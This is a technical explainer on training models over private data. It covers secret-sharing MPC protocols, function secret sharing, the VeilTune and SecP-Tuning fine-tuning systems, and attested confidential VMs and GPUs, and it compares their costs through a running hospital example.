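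An example with a scale of 100 and a modulus of 10,000 shows why. The product 1.50 × 0.25 becomes 150 × 25 = 3,750, which the servers must reduce to 37 or 38. Suppose their shares are 8,120 and 5,630. P divides its share by 100 and gets 81. Q treats its share as the negative number 5,630 − 10,000 = −4,370 and gets −43. The sum is 38, which is correct. But 1,250 and 2,500 are also valid shares of 3,750. With these, P gets 12, Q treats 2,500 as −7,500 and gets −75, and the sum is −63. The servers have computed −0.63 instead of 0.375, and neither can detect the error.

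The failure happens when the two shares add up to the value directly, without passing the modulus. In this small example, that is more than a third of all possible sharings. It is rare with a modulus of 2⁶⁴ and a scale of 2¹⁶. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VeilTune* that the chance is about |x|/2³¹ for a product of size x, or one in two billion when x is 1. But each failure causes an error of about 2³², and a training step truncates millions of values, some of them large. In the upper layers of RoBERTa-large, a public language model, a few inputs to the normalisation step reach about 1,500. Their squares exceed two million, so truncating them fails about once in a thousand times. Exact truncation protocols avoid these errors but add communication to every product.

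### Comparing hidden numbers

To compute ReLU, the maximum inside softmax or any clipping, the servers must determine whether a hidden number is negative. Modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can represent negative numbers, so that 93 means −7. If P holds 62, the value is 7 when Q holds 45 and −7 when Q holds 31. Neither server can tell the sign from its own share.

The servers can get the sign by converting their shares into shares of the individual bits and running a binary adder on them. The top bit of the result is the sign. Every AND operation in the adder needs a message. An adder that passes the carry from bit to bit takes about 64 rounds of communication for 64-bit numbers, while faster adders need far fewer rounds but send more data. In Xie and colleagues' system, built on the MPC library CrypTen, each comparison takes 432 bytes per party. If a value is known to be small, the servers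 can first drop the upper bits of their shares, which reduces this to 192 bytes for 32-bit shares and 88 for 16-bit ones.

Function secret sharing avoids most of this traffic by having the dealer split a function into two keys, rather than a value into two shares. Suppose x is −7, stored as 93, and the servers need to know whether it is negative. The dealer picks a random mask r = 38, which neither server knows, and gives each server a share of it. The dealer also prepares a table with one entry for each number the servers might open, showing whether that number minus r is negative. Entry 31 is 1 because 31 − 38 is negative, and entry 45 is 0 because 45 − 38 is positive. The dealer splits every entry into shares. The servers then open x + r, which is 131, or 31 modulo 100, and look up entry 31. P might find 58 in its table and Q 43, which add up to 101, or 1 modulo 100. The servers now hold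 shares of the answer and have seen only the random-looking number 31.

For 64-bit numbers, the table would be too long to store. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compress each table into a key of about one 128-bit word per input bit, or roughly a kilobyte. To look up one entry, a server follows a path through a binary tree and does a few AES encryptions at each of 63 levels. The paper's ReLU takes three rounds, and each server sends 40 bytes, 24 of them for the comparison.

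The drawback is that each key works only once. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.1 GB of offline material for a single prediction by the language model BERT-Base on 128 tokens (words or word pieces), and 256 GB for LLaMA2-7B. Those figures are for inference, and each training step needs new keys for every comparison in every example of the batch. The method can still make training faster and reduce communication. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune language models between a server and its clients, and ran 2.23 times faster than a system built on ordinary secret sharing while sending about a quarter as much data.

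### The hospitals' gradient step, counted in rounds

With comparisons available, the hospitals can replace the cubic polynomial that made training diverge under HE when z left its interval. The replacement is the line u = 0.5 + 0.25z, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The clipped value is ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), which takes two ReLUs per patient. At z = 12 it is 1, whereas the cubic gave −0.45.

The Beaver formula uses only ordinary rules of multiplication and addition, so it works for matrices too. For a batch of 1,024 patients with 32 entries each, the servers can open the masked record matrix X − A once and use it in both the forward and backward pass. The numbers below use the counts from Pentyala and colleagues for 64-bit shares.

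| Operation | Rounds | Kilobytes sent by each server |
|---|---|---|
| Open the masked records and weights to get z | 1 | 262.4 |
| Two ReLUs per patient to get p | 3 | 81.9 |
| Open the masked errors p − y to get the gradient | 1 | 8.2 |
| Subtract labels, truncate, update the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 352.5 |

The dealer must also send each server about 2 MB of comparison keys per step, nearly six times the online traffic. From the second pass over the data, the online traffic falls to about 90 KB per step, because the records and their masks have not changed and the servers can reuse the opened matrix. The weights stay in shares between steps, so the servers never learn them, and there is no equivalent of the bootstrapping used in HE. Training can continue for as many steps as the dealer has prepared material for.

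### Two parties, three parties or many

The dealer sees none of the data, but anyone who knows a and sees x − a can work out x, so a two-party arrangement relies on a dealer that colludes with neither server. The servers can also produce triples between themselves, using either homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's messages without the sender learning which. Both methods are much less efficient. CrypTen (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a trusted third party for efficiency. Comparison keys are even harder to produce without a dealer. According to Xue and colleagues, generating them takes a round of communication for each level of the tree. Some recent designs instead run the dealer inside protected hardware.

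A third computing party can replace the dealer if at most one of the three is corrupt. In replicated secret sharing, x is the sum of three pieces, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. P holds x₁ and x₂, Q holds x₂ and x₃, and R holds x₃ and x₁. Any two parties can recover x, but one alone cannot. With y shared the same way, the product xy has nine terms, each of which at least one party can compute. P computes x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, and Q and R compute the corresponding three terms each. Each party adds a random mask to its subtotal, where the three masks sum to zero, and sends the result to one neighbour so that every party again holds two pieces. This takes one round and 8 bytes per party, half as much data as the Beaver method, and requires no triples.

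Some systems add a fourth server. *Panther*, a 2025 framework for training graph neural networks in the cloud, gives each of four servers two pieces of each value, and any two servers can reconstruct it. Trident, another four-party system, tolerates one corrupt party. In figures collected by Khan and colleagues, it trains neural networks 3.6 to 62 times faster on a LAN than ABY3, a three-party system. The fourth server speeds up training because honest machines can cover more of the cross terms, but the data owners have to find a fourth operator they trust not to collude.

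If the hospitals don't want to trust any majority of the parties, they can split each value into as many shares as there are parties. CrypTen does this for any number of parties, and the data stay private even if all but one pool what they hold, provided they follow the protocol. Comparisons are slower because the parties have to add up more sets of bits. CrypTen still needs its third party for the triples.

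For larger groups with an honest majority, Shamir's secret sharing works better. A dealer draws a line through the secret and gives each party a different point on it. If the secret is 7 at position 0 and the slope is 20, the parties at positions 1, 2 and 3 get 27, 47 and 67. Any two parties can combine their points to recover the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. If the dealer instead uses a curve that takes five points to determine, five parties have to collude. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, observe that most MPC protocols for deep learning support at most four parties. They store several secrets in one curve, which cut total communication by a factor of up to 6.8 compared with an earlier scheme of the same kind, but they measured only inference, not training.

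In Falcon, a three-server system by Wagh, Tople and colleagues (2020), any number of data holders send replicated shares of their records to the three servers and can then go offline. With thirty hospitals instead of three, the training set would be larger, but each multiplication would take no more work. How the data is split between the hospitals hardly matters either. The servers stack the shares of different patients in a horizontal split, and put the columns from different hospitals side by side in a vertical split. Once the hospitals have matched their patients, the servers can do either without communicating.

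The servers must belong to different trust domains, so that no administrator controls two of them. Liu and colleagues argue that two servers in one cloud data centre don't meet this requirement, because a malicious employee of the provider could read the memory of both. Organisations therefore often place the servers in different clouds, where each round of communication takes longer and providers charge for outgoing data. Liu and colleagues propose putting separately owned machines next to each other instead. With a fast direct link and software rewritten for it, a matrix multiplication on secret shares ran about ten times faster than on a conventional LAN.

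### Catching a party that cheats

All of this assumes that the servers follow the protocol. If Q adds 1 to its share before opening a value, P accepts a wrong result and cannot detect the error. The SPDZ family of protocols uses authenticated shares to detect such changes, attaching a tag to every value. The tag of x is Δx, where Δ is a secret number that the servers hold only in shares.

Suppose the modulus is now 101, Δ is 17 (P holds 60 and Q holds 58) and x is 7 (P holds 62 and Q holds 46). The tag is 17 × 7 = 119, which is 18 modulo 101, and P and Q hold shares of 70 and 49. If Q cheats and sends 47 instead of 46, the shares of x add up to 8. Each server then subtracts 8 times its share of Δ from its share of the tag. P gets 70 − 480, which is 95 modulo 101, and Q gets 49 − 464, which is 90. They commit to these numbers before revealing them. If Q had been honest, the numbers would add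 up to 0, but here they add up to 84, so P stops. To pass the check, Q would have to announce 6 instead of 90. Modulo 101, 6 is 17 more than 90, so Q would have to know Δ.

Q has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing Δ here, and almost no chance with a modulus of about 2⁶¹. With a modulus of 100, however, Q could cheat successfully half the time. If it added 50 to its share, the tag would have to change by 50Δ, which is 0 if Δ is even and 50 if Δ is odd. For the same reason, simple tags are unsafe modulo 2⁶⁴, the modulus that processors handle fastest.

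The check roughly doubles the data and time needed, and sometimes more than doubles them. Xue and colleagues estimate that protecting a BERT-Base prediction raises the offline material from 17.1 to 37.6 GB and the time on a LAN from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds. Sending the material takes most of that time. They use three tags per value, so each value takes 32 bytes per server instead of 8, and the servers repeat the matrix arithmetic for each tag. These figures come from a performance model of inference, so they are a poor guide to the exact overhead in training.

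An honest majority makes cheating easier to catch. In the three-party arrangement, P lacks only the piece x₃, and both Q and R hold a copy, so P can ask both and compare. Falcon, by Wagh and colleagues, relies on this redundancy for its protection, and its servers abort when they find a discrepancy. Aborting protects the data but lets a single malicious server end the training. Some four-party protocols can keep training after they detect a fault. In Khan and colleagues' account of Fantastic Four, the servers narrow the fault down to two of them, drop one of the two and continue with three.

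### The systems that made training practical

SecureML (2017) was the first efficient protocol for training neural networks under MPC, according to Khan and colleagues. It used two servers and introduced the local truncation described above, but it was very slow over a WAN. ABY3 used three servers and introduced more efficient ways to switch between ordinary and bitwise shares. Khan and colleagues report that it trained neural networks 55,000 times faster than SecureML's two-party version.

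Falcon, from 2020, extended three-party training to deep image networks such as AlexNet and VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. It added a protected form of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. This step is even more important when nobody can watch the training. Falcon trained about 4.4 times faster than ABY3 and also protected against one malicious server.

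CrypTen (2021) made MPC accessible to people who know machine learning but not cryptography. Its interface closely follows that of the machine learning library PyTorch, and it computes gradients automatically. It also runs on GPUs, which have no fast matrix product for 64-bit integers. Their floating-point numbers represent integers exactly only up to 2⁵³, and a single rounding error in a share ruins the result. To keep the arithmetic exact, CrypTen splits each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit parts and adds up ten smaller products.

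Piranha, a later GPU system, can run two-, three- and four-party protocols and trains 16 to 48 times faster than CPU versions of the same protocols. According to Khan and colleagues, it was the first system that could train a network with over 100 million parameters on the CIFAR-10 images in less than a day and a half.

### Fine-tuning a language model with VeilTune

Those systems mostly train image classifiers from scratch. VeilTune, which Xie and colleagues published in November 2026, instead fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a model with 24 transformer blocks and public weights. It adds LoRA matrices of rank 4 to the query and value projections in each of the last eight blocks, for a total of about 131,000 trainable parameters. The two computing parties are a data owner, who wants to hide its texts and labels, and a model owner, who wants to hide the LoRA matrices (together called an adapter).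 A trusted dealer supplies the triples. The protocol assumes both parties are semi-honest, so it doesn't detect cheating.

The data owner runs the first sixteen blocks in cleartext, since it has the public weights and its own texts. It then splits the output and the labels into shares, and the model owner does the same with the adapter. The two parties use these shares to run the last eight blocks, the loss, the whole backward pass and the Adam optimiser (a refinement of the gradient step that adjusts the step size for each weight). They open nothing until the end, when the model owner receives the finished adapter. Revealing intermediate values would reduce the computation needed for training, but it would also let the data owner copy the adapter. During training, the protocol reveals only the length of each text and the position of the word to predict. Padding can hide the lengths but requires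 more computation.

Xie and colleagues ran the two parties on servers with one A100 GPU each. They emulated a LAN with 3 Gbps of bandwidth and a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, and a WAN with 200 Mbps and 40 milliseconds. The table shows the resources used by one step on SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, with batches of 32 texts.

| Stage | Seconds, LAN | Seconds, WAN | GB per party |
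|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products, forward pass | 4.9 | 34.6 | 0.7 |
| Softmax | 8.4 | 99.7 | 3.1 |
| GELU | 26.5 | 322 | 15.3 |
| Normalisation | 3.8 | 39.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Backward pass | 9.5 | 89.9 | 2.9 |
| Optimiser and skipping | 6.3 | 76.0 | 3.3 |
| Total | 59.6 | 664 | 25.9 |

GELU accounts for 59% of the traffic. Each token passes through 4,096 GELUs in every block, so a batch needs about 16 million GELU evaluations per step, each using nearly a kilobyte of traffic. VeilTune uses ReLU for inputs below −4 or above 4, where it nearly equals GELU, and a polynomial in between. This takes two comparisons per input, which the parties do on shares shortened to 32 bits. These comparisons can give a wrong answer near a boundary, but the formulas on either side agree closely enough there that the error doesn't matter.

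The matrix products add little overhead because most of the weights are public. The backward pass takes about a seventh of the forward pass's traffic because the parties save the derivatives during the forward pass and then only need to multiply. In FELID, the encrypted fine-tuning system described earlier, the matrix products of the backward pass took more than twice as long as those of the forward pass.

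Most of VeilTune's traffic comes from real words because it avoids padding. Ordinary training pads all texts in a batch to the same length, but VeilTune joins the real tokens end to end. In the last block, it also computes only the position that the classifier reads. Excluding the optimiser, a training step takes 22.6 GB of traffic. It would take 42.0 GB with padding, or 25.5 GB if the last block computed every position.

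Truncation errors remain a problem. A corrupted value usually spreads into the gradient and produces entries of around 10 million, while normal entries are below 1 or so. If such a gradient reached Adam, its running averages would carry the error into every later step. So the parties compare every gradient entry with 10 and compute a secret bit o, which is 1 if all entries pass. They then update each stored number ω, whose new value would be ω′, to

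ω + o(ω′ − ω)

If o is 0, nothing changes. The parties never open o, so neither finds out which steps the protocol dropped. Over 1,650 steps in twelve training runs, the largest gradient entry was below 1 in 1,037 steps and above a million in 532, so the exact threshold makes little difference. When Xie and colleagues trained without skipping on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 38 corrupted steps left accuracy at 52.7%, close to chance, compared with 65.7% with skipping.

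Very small numbers are also a problem, because anything below about 0.000015 rounds to zero at a scale of 2¹⁶. This includes many gradient entries and 91% of Adam's running averages of squared gradients on SST-2. VeilTune multiplies the gradient by 256 at the start of the backward pass and divides it by 256 at the end, which cuts the error in the gradient from 16% to 0.5%. It rescales the squared averages in a similar way.

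A full run takes 150 steps (100 on RTE). The other two tasks are AG News, where the model sorts news items by topic, and Yelp, where it classifies reviews as positive or negative. The accuracy figures are averages over three runs.

| | SST-2 | AG News | RTE | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per text | 17 | 56 | 68 | 100 |
| Hours, LAN | 2.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Hours, WAN | 27.7 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 126.2 |
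| Terabytes per party | 3.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 20.5 |
| Share of steps skipped | 10% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy, VeilTune | 86.4% | 87.0% | 65.0% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy, same training in cleartext | 86.7% | 87.6% | 66.5% | 92.0% |

The 0.3-point difference on SST-2 is well within the variation between runs. Longer texts contain more products that can fail, so more steps are lost, even though the parties carry out those steps in full. On Yelp, about 10 of the 20.5 terabytes went into updates that were discarded. The totals exclude the dealer's material, which adds 6.8 GB per step on SST-2, or about another terabyte per run.

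These runs used only 16 training examples per class. On SST-2 that is 32 texts, so every step used the entire training set, and losing a tenth of the steps did little harm. It is less clear that a long run over many different examples could lose half its steps without much harm. Larger datasets also take more time and communication. At the SST-2 rate, a single pass over 10,000 short texts would take about 5 hours and transfer about 8 terabytes on a LAN, or 58 hours on a WAN.

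VeilTune has a single data owner rather than several hospitals. But each hospital could run the first sixteen blocks on its own texts and send shares of the output to two computing parties, and the rest of the protocol would stay the same, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

### SecP-Tuning, which skips the backward pass

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) had pursued the same goal differently, by eliminating the backward pass and the optimiser from fine-tuning under MPC. In ordinary fine-tuning under MPC, one step that updates all the weights of RoBERTa-large sends about 970 GB between the parties on texts of 512 tokens, and nearly three quarters of that traffic comes from those two parts.

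In SecP-Tuning, the data owner trains a prompt, a list of 50 artificial tokens placed in front of each text, and keeps it on its own machine. It sends shares of the prompt and the text to two servers that must not collude. The servers, which hold shares of the model's weights, run the forward pass and return shares of the output. The data owner combines these, computes the loss in cleartext and chooses which prompts to try next with a gradient-free search method that needs only each candidate's loss. SecP-Tuning also replaces softmax attention with an approximation based on cosines, each of which the servers can compute in one round. This cuts the forward pass's communication from 205 to 57 GB.

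The search needs far more forward passes than gradient training. SecP-Tuning evaluates 20 candidate prompts per step for up to 400 steps. Its SST-2 run took 8.8 hours and sent 14.2 terabytes over a LAN, about three and a half times VeilTune's time and traffic. Xie and colleagues also tested a simpler gradient-free method on their own adapter. It needed 929 steps to come within a point of its final accuracy, compared with 58 for Adam, and used about 24 times as much traffic as Adam.

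Part of VeilTune's lead comes from protecting less of the model. SecP-Tuning hides all the weights, so every matrix product multiplies two secrets, whereas VeilTune multiplies mostly by public weights, which the parties can do without communicating. A developer who wants to keep the whole model secret could not use VeilTune as it stands. The timings also come from different machines, although both groups used A100 GPUs and emulated the same LAN.

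SecP-Tuning reached 88.1% accuracy on SST-2, better than VeilTune's 86.4%, but was well behind on the other tasks, with 85.2% on Yelp, 81.3% on AG News and 53.0% on RTE. Xie and colleagues tried to separate the causes by training their adapter in cleartext with SecP-Tuning's search method. On average across the four tasks, training an adapter instead of a prompt gained 4.8 points, and using gradients gained another 1.5. Most of the accuracy gap therefore comes from what the parties train, and gradients help mainly by reducing the number of training steps.

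## How does a trusted execution environment train a model?

A TEE runs an ordinary training program on cleartext and keeps the rest of the machine from reading it, whereas HE and MPC rebuild the gradient step from operations that work on hidden numbers. The hospitals' program can compute the sigmoid exactly, so it needs neither the cubic polynomial nor the clipped line. It can also check the loss during training and stop when the model no longer improves, which a server working on ciphertexts cannot do. But the hospitals have to be sure that a machine they don't control is running their program and that nobody can look inside it.

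### Isolation and memory encryption

A TEE has to shut out the hypervisor as well as the operating system. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs). It can normally read the memory of every VM, so the processor blocks its access to the TEE's memory.

The processor also encrypts what it writes to main memory, because access rules alone don't stop someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory chips. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, the keys stay in a unit on the chip called the memory encryption engine. If an administrator dumps the memory after the hospitals' first step, the weights (0.05, 0.03, −0.06) look like random bytes. Newer designs also detect tampering, so an administrator can't swap in old or altered data unnoticed. Their makers generally don't promise to stop side-channel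 attacks or sophisticated physical attacks.

The protected area can be an enclave or a confidential VM. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, holds a single program or part of one. A confidential VM, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, holds an operating system and everything that runs on it.

### Proving which program is running

When a confidential VM starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes, and the hashes taken at start-up are called measurements. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a remote user receives these measurements under TDX. The VM requests a report containing its measurements from the TDX module, the Intel component that manages confidential VMs. It passes the report to a separate quoting enclave on the same machine, which signs it with an attestation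 key to produce a quote. The attestation key is signed by a key that Intel has certified. A hospital that receives the quote checks the signatures against Intel's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

A genuine quote doesn't prove who is at the other end of the connection. The cloud company could forward a quote from a real confidential VM and then supply its own encryption key. To prevent this, the VM generates a fresh pair of keys, and the quote includes a hash of the public key. Only the measured VM can read what a hospital encrypts with that key.

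### The hospitals' training run

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Travelling*, designed a system for data owners who trust neither one another nor the operator of the machines, and they give hospitals training a cancer detection model as an example. A single VM, which they call the orchestrator, does the training. It contains no data when it starts, so every owner can inspect all of it beforehand, and once it is running it refuses access to everybody, including the owners. With a VM of this kind, the three hospitals' run would go as follows:

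1. The hospitals agree on the contents of the VM: the operating system, the libraries and the training program, with the learning rate, the number of steps and the rule for who gets the model. Each hospital works out the measurements that this software should produce.
2. The cloud company starts the VM. If the training needs a GPU, the VM checks that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode.
3. Each hospital asks for a quote and checks it. If the company has added a line that copies records to disk, the measurements are different and the hospital sends nothing.
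4. Each hospital uploads its encrypted records and then sends the key to them, encrypted so that only the measured VM can read it.
5. The program combines the records, trains the model and sends the encrypted weights to the hospitals. The company then shuts down the VM.

In a horizontal split, the program puts the hospitals' rows in one table. In a vertical split, it matches the patients by an identifier and joins the columns. The patient lists go into the VM with the other data, so the hospitals can skip the separate matching step that HE and MPC require. Adding a fourth hospital makes the table longer or wider and changes little else. In Zhao and colleagues' design, an owner can also join late or leave early, and training continues as long as at least one owner is online.

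Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the agreed code writes gradients to a log file outside the VM, the quote will still be correct and the patients' records will leak. The hospitals therefore have to review the code, or pay somebody to do it. They have to repeat the review after every change, because even a security update to a library produces new measurements.

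Schambach and colleagues point out another gap, which is that TDX does not protect the VM from people who can log in to it. Cloud companies often manage their machines with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises software across many servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential VM with one standard command. TDX does not prevent this because it protects the VM from software outside it, and the administrator's commands run inside.

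Schambach and colleagues' system, ENCLAVEX, gives the data keys to the training program rather than to the whole VM. A module in the VM's operating system hashes the program and signs the result. A key service, which the users have attested and which runs in its own TEE, releases the keys only if the hash matches the users' policy. The module also switches off the functions for dumping memory, so an administrator who gets into the VM can't use them to copy the keys. Schambach and colleagues tested the speed only for inference, where the extra layer did not measurably slow down a language model with 8 billion parameters.

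### From enclaves to confidential GPUs

Intel's SGX came first, but developers had to modify a program before it would run in an enclave, and many programs and libraries were incompatible. This was a serious obstacle for training programs, which usually depend on many libraries. Confidential VMs removed it because they can run unmodified programs. However, the hospitals now have to trust a whole operating system, and a flaw in any part of it could expose the records. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, users must trust many times more code than with the cryptographic methods.

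According to the same article, protection on a processor alone makes many workloads take between 20% and 100% longer. This would barely matter for the hospitals' logistic regression, since a batch of 1,024 patients takes about 65,000 multiplications, which one processor core does in well under a millisecond.

CPUs are slow for large neural networks, even outside a TEE. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud companies run language models, concludes that CPU-based TEEs can't read memory fast enough for models with 70 billion parameters, and that these models need protected GPUs. That conclusion is about inference, but the case for GPUs is stronger for training, which also needs a backward pass that takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

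A confidential VM can't safely use an ordinary GPU. The GPU is a separate device on the PCIe bus, which connects a server's processor to its add-on cards, so the VM has to treat it as untrusted. Anything the VM sends it in cleartext is exposed to the operator. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) presents an experimental solution that Microsoft Research and Graphcore, a maker of AI chips, built into a Graphcore chip. The chip encrypted its own traffic and could attest itself. This protection slowed standard training tasks by less than 5%, and the chip was up to 17 times faster than confidential computing on AMD processors. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercially available GPU with a TEE. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300.

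*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how such a GPU joins a confidential VM. On starting, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper on the bus cannot work out. Next, the VM attests the GPU by sending it a random number. The GPU returns that number and its own measurements, signed with a key that traces back to an identity key in the chip. The VM checks the signature, confirms that the certificates have not been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. Programs can run on the GPU only after these checks.

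The GPU computes on cleartext and stores it in memory that sits in the same sealed package as its processor. A hardware firewall blocks attempts to read that memory over the bus.

The VM and the GPU cannot read each other's memory, so they exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can see. The driver encrypts the data and puts them in the buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts them. In the other direction, the GPU encrypts and the driver decrypts. On the B200, this path carries about 10 GB per second and uses only one processor core per GPU, even when others are free. Training slows less than this rate might suggest, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory and mostly the training data and commands have to cross. *PipeLLM* (2024) avoided part of the delay by predicting which data the GPU would need next and encrypting them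 in advance. It kept the overhead of serving and fine-tuning language models below 19.6%.

Large datasets, such as years of hospital scans, take a long time to send to the training VM over an encrypted network connection. Zhao and colleagues instead pass one GPU between the VMs that hold the data. Each hospital keeps its data in its own confidential VM. The orchestrator passes the GPU's connection and session keys to hospital A's VM, which copies a portion of its data straight into the GPU and then returns the GPU. Before the GPU goes to hospital B, the orchestrator erases A's data from it and changes the keys, since A could otherwise decrypt B's transfer. Normally a GPU belongs to one VM at a time and loses everything when it moves to another, so they had to modify NVIDIA's driver. In their H100 prototype, handing over 512 MiB was between 4.5 and more than 1,100 times faster than sending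 it over the network, depending on bandwidth. However, all the VMs need a direct PCIe connection to the same GPU, so the hospitals must first get their data into one data centre.

### What protection costs on eight GPUs

A model with tens of billions of parameters is usually too large to train on one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer. The GPUs then add up their partial results for that layer, an operation called an all-reduce. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When the experts sit on different GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange tokens. This traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The Hopper generation leaves NVLink unencrypted in its eight-GPU protected mode, while Blackwell encrypts it.

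Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. They used the same disks and GPUs throughout and changed only the GPUs' protection setting and the type of VM. With 16-bit numbers, a training step of a dense model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without. With 8-bit numbers, it took 18.0 seconds with protection and 14.5 without. A step of a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters took 2.40 seconds with protection and 2.16 without.

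Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits from low figures. The models were also in-house, so the runs are hard for others to repeat. The nearest thing to a check is *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), in which Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public models. Their company, Tinfoil, also sells confidential computing, and they ran each configuration only once per mode. They report lost throughput, which the table converts into extra time.

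| Measured by | Model | GPUs | Training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Dense, 41 billion | 8 × B200 | 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Dense, 41 billion | 8 × B200 | 8-bit | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture of experts, 43 billion | 8 × B200 | All weights | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 8 × H200 | All weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8 × B300 | All weights | 27% |
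| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 8 × H200 | LoRA | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8 × B300 | LoRA | 42% |

The two companies agree that the arithmetic is no slower. Once the data are on the GPU, matrix multiplications run on cleartext as usual, and the slowdown occurs when data leave the chip. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In a separate test on four B200s, protection cut the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second. A small message from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

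Encrypting the traffic probably explains only part of the slowdown. At those speeds an all-reduce takes 19% longer, so the dense model would have to spend about 70% of its time on communication for that alone to make it 13% slower overall. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and almost the same delay on Hopper, where the NVLink traffic isn't encrypted. They suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does fixed work before every exchange. Protection also turns off the Blackwell feature that lets the switch between the GPUs do the adding in an all-reduce. The switch is outside the protected area and can't work on ciphertexts, so the GPUs have to pass the partial sums among themselves.

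In Asad and Grunseid's runs, the 8-bit step took slightly longer than the 16-bit one even without protection. This contradicts their explanation for the 24% at 8 bits, which is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. The reason for the 24% is unclear, but their advice to use 16-bit numbers still fits the measurements.

LoRA slows down the most because it gives the GPU less arithmetic per step, while the processor still has to send it many commands. On a single B200, each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, and in the eight-GPU configuration a protected command took about 31. A thousand commands add between 10 and 30 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 14-second step but considerable in a step that takes a tenth of a second. Organisations that share sensitive records are more likely to fine-tune an existing model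 than to train a large one from scratch, so the LoRA figures may be more realistic for them.

The slowdown also depends heavily on software. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests on one B200, it was 35 to 39% with a standard serving program and under 1% with a patched one that did not wait for each copy from the GPU to finish. Nobody has shown a similar improvement for training, but differences in training software might explain part of the gap between the two companies' figures.

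*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier university study, found much larger slowdowns. It studied data parallelism, where every GPU has a copy of the whole model, trains on different examples and averages its gradients with the others. In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs split the gradients into chunks and pass them around in a circle, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With n GPUs and k all-reduces per training step, each GPU encrypts or decrypts a chunk 4k(n − 1) times per step. The language model GPT-2-XL does 142 all-reduces per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU does 1,704 of these operations. Training became 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL and 8.68 times slower on average across six models.

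NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that supported several protected GPUs in one VM, so Lee and colleagues emulated the protection with their own encryption software, which ran on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. Blackwell's built-in encryption reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by only about 10 to 20%, so the slowdowns they measured are far higher than those on current hardware. Their remedy, collecting gradients into larger pieces, still makes sense wherever each exchange has a fixed overhead. It reduced the number of exchanges for GPT-2-XL from 145 to 9, although each took 1.6 times as long to protect. On four GPUs, this cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

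### Training across several machines

All of these measurements come from single machines, as neither Asad and Grunseid nor Verma and Drean studied training across several hosts. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks it. Gradients sent to another machine must therefore go from the GPU through the bounce buffer to the processor, over the network to the other processor, and through a second bounce buffer to the other GPU.

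For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose two machines, each with eight B200s, train copies of the 41-billion-parameter model and average their gradients after every step. In 16-bit numbers, the gradients take up 82 GB, or about 10 GB per GPU. At 10 GB per second, each GPU needs a second to send its share and another to receive the other machine's results, which adds about two seconds to a step of 15.8 seconds. The mixture-of-experts model has about as many gradients to exchange, but its step takes only 2.4 seconds, so the step time would nearly double. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the path to the GPU carried only 3.5 GB per second, which would make both delays about three times as long. The network adds more time, though machines can do some of the sending while the GPUs are still computing.

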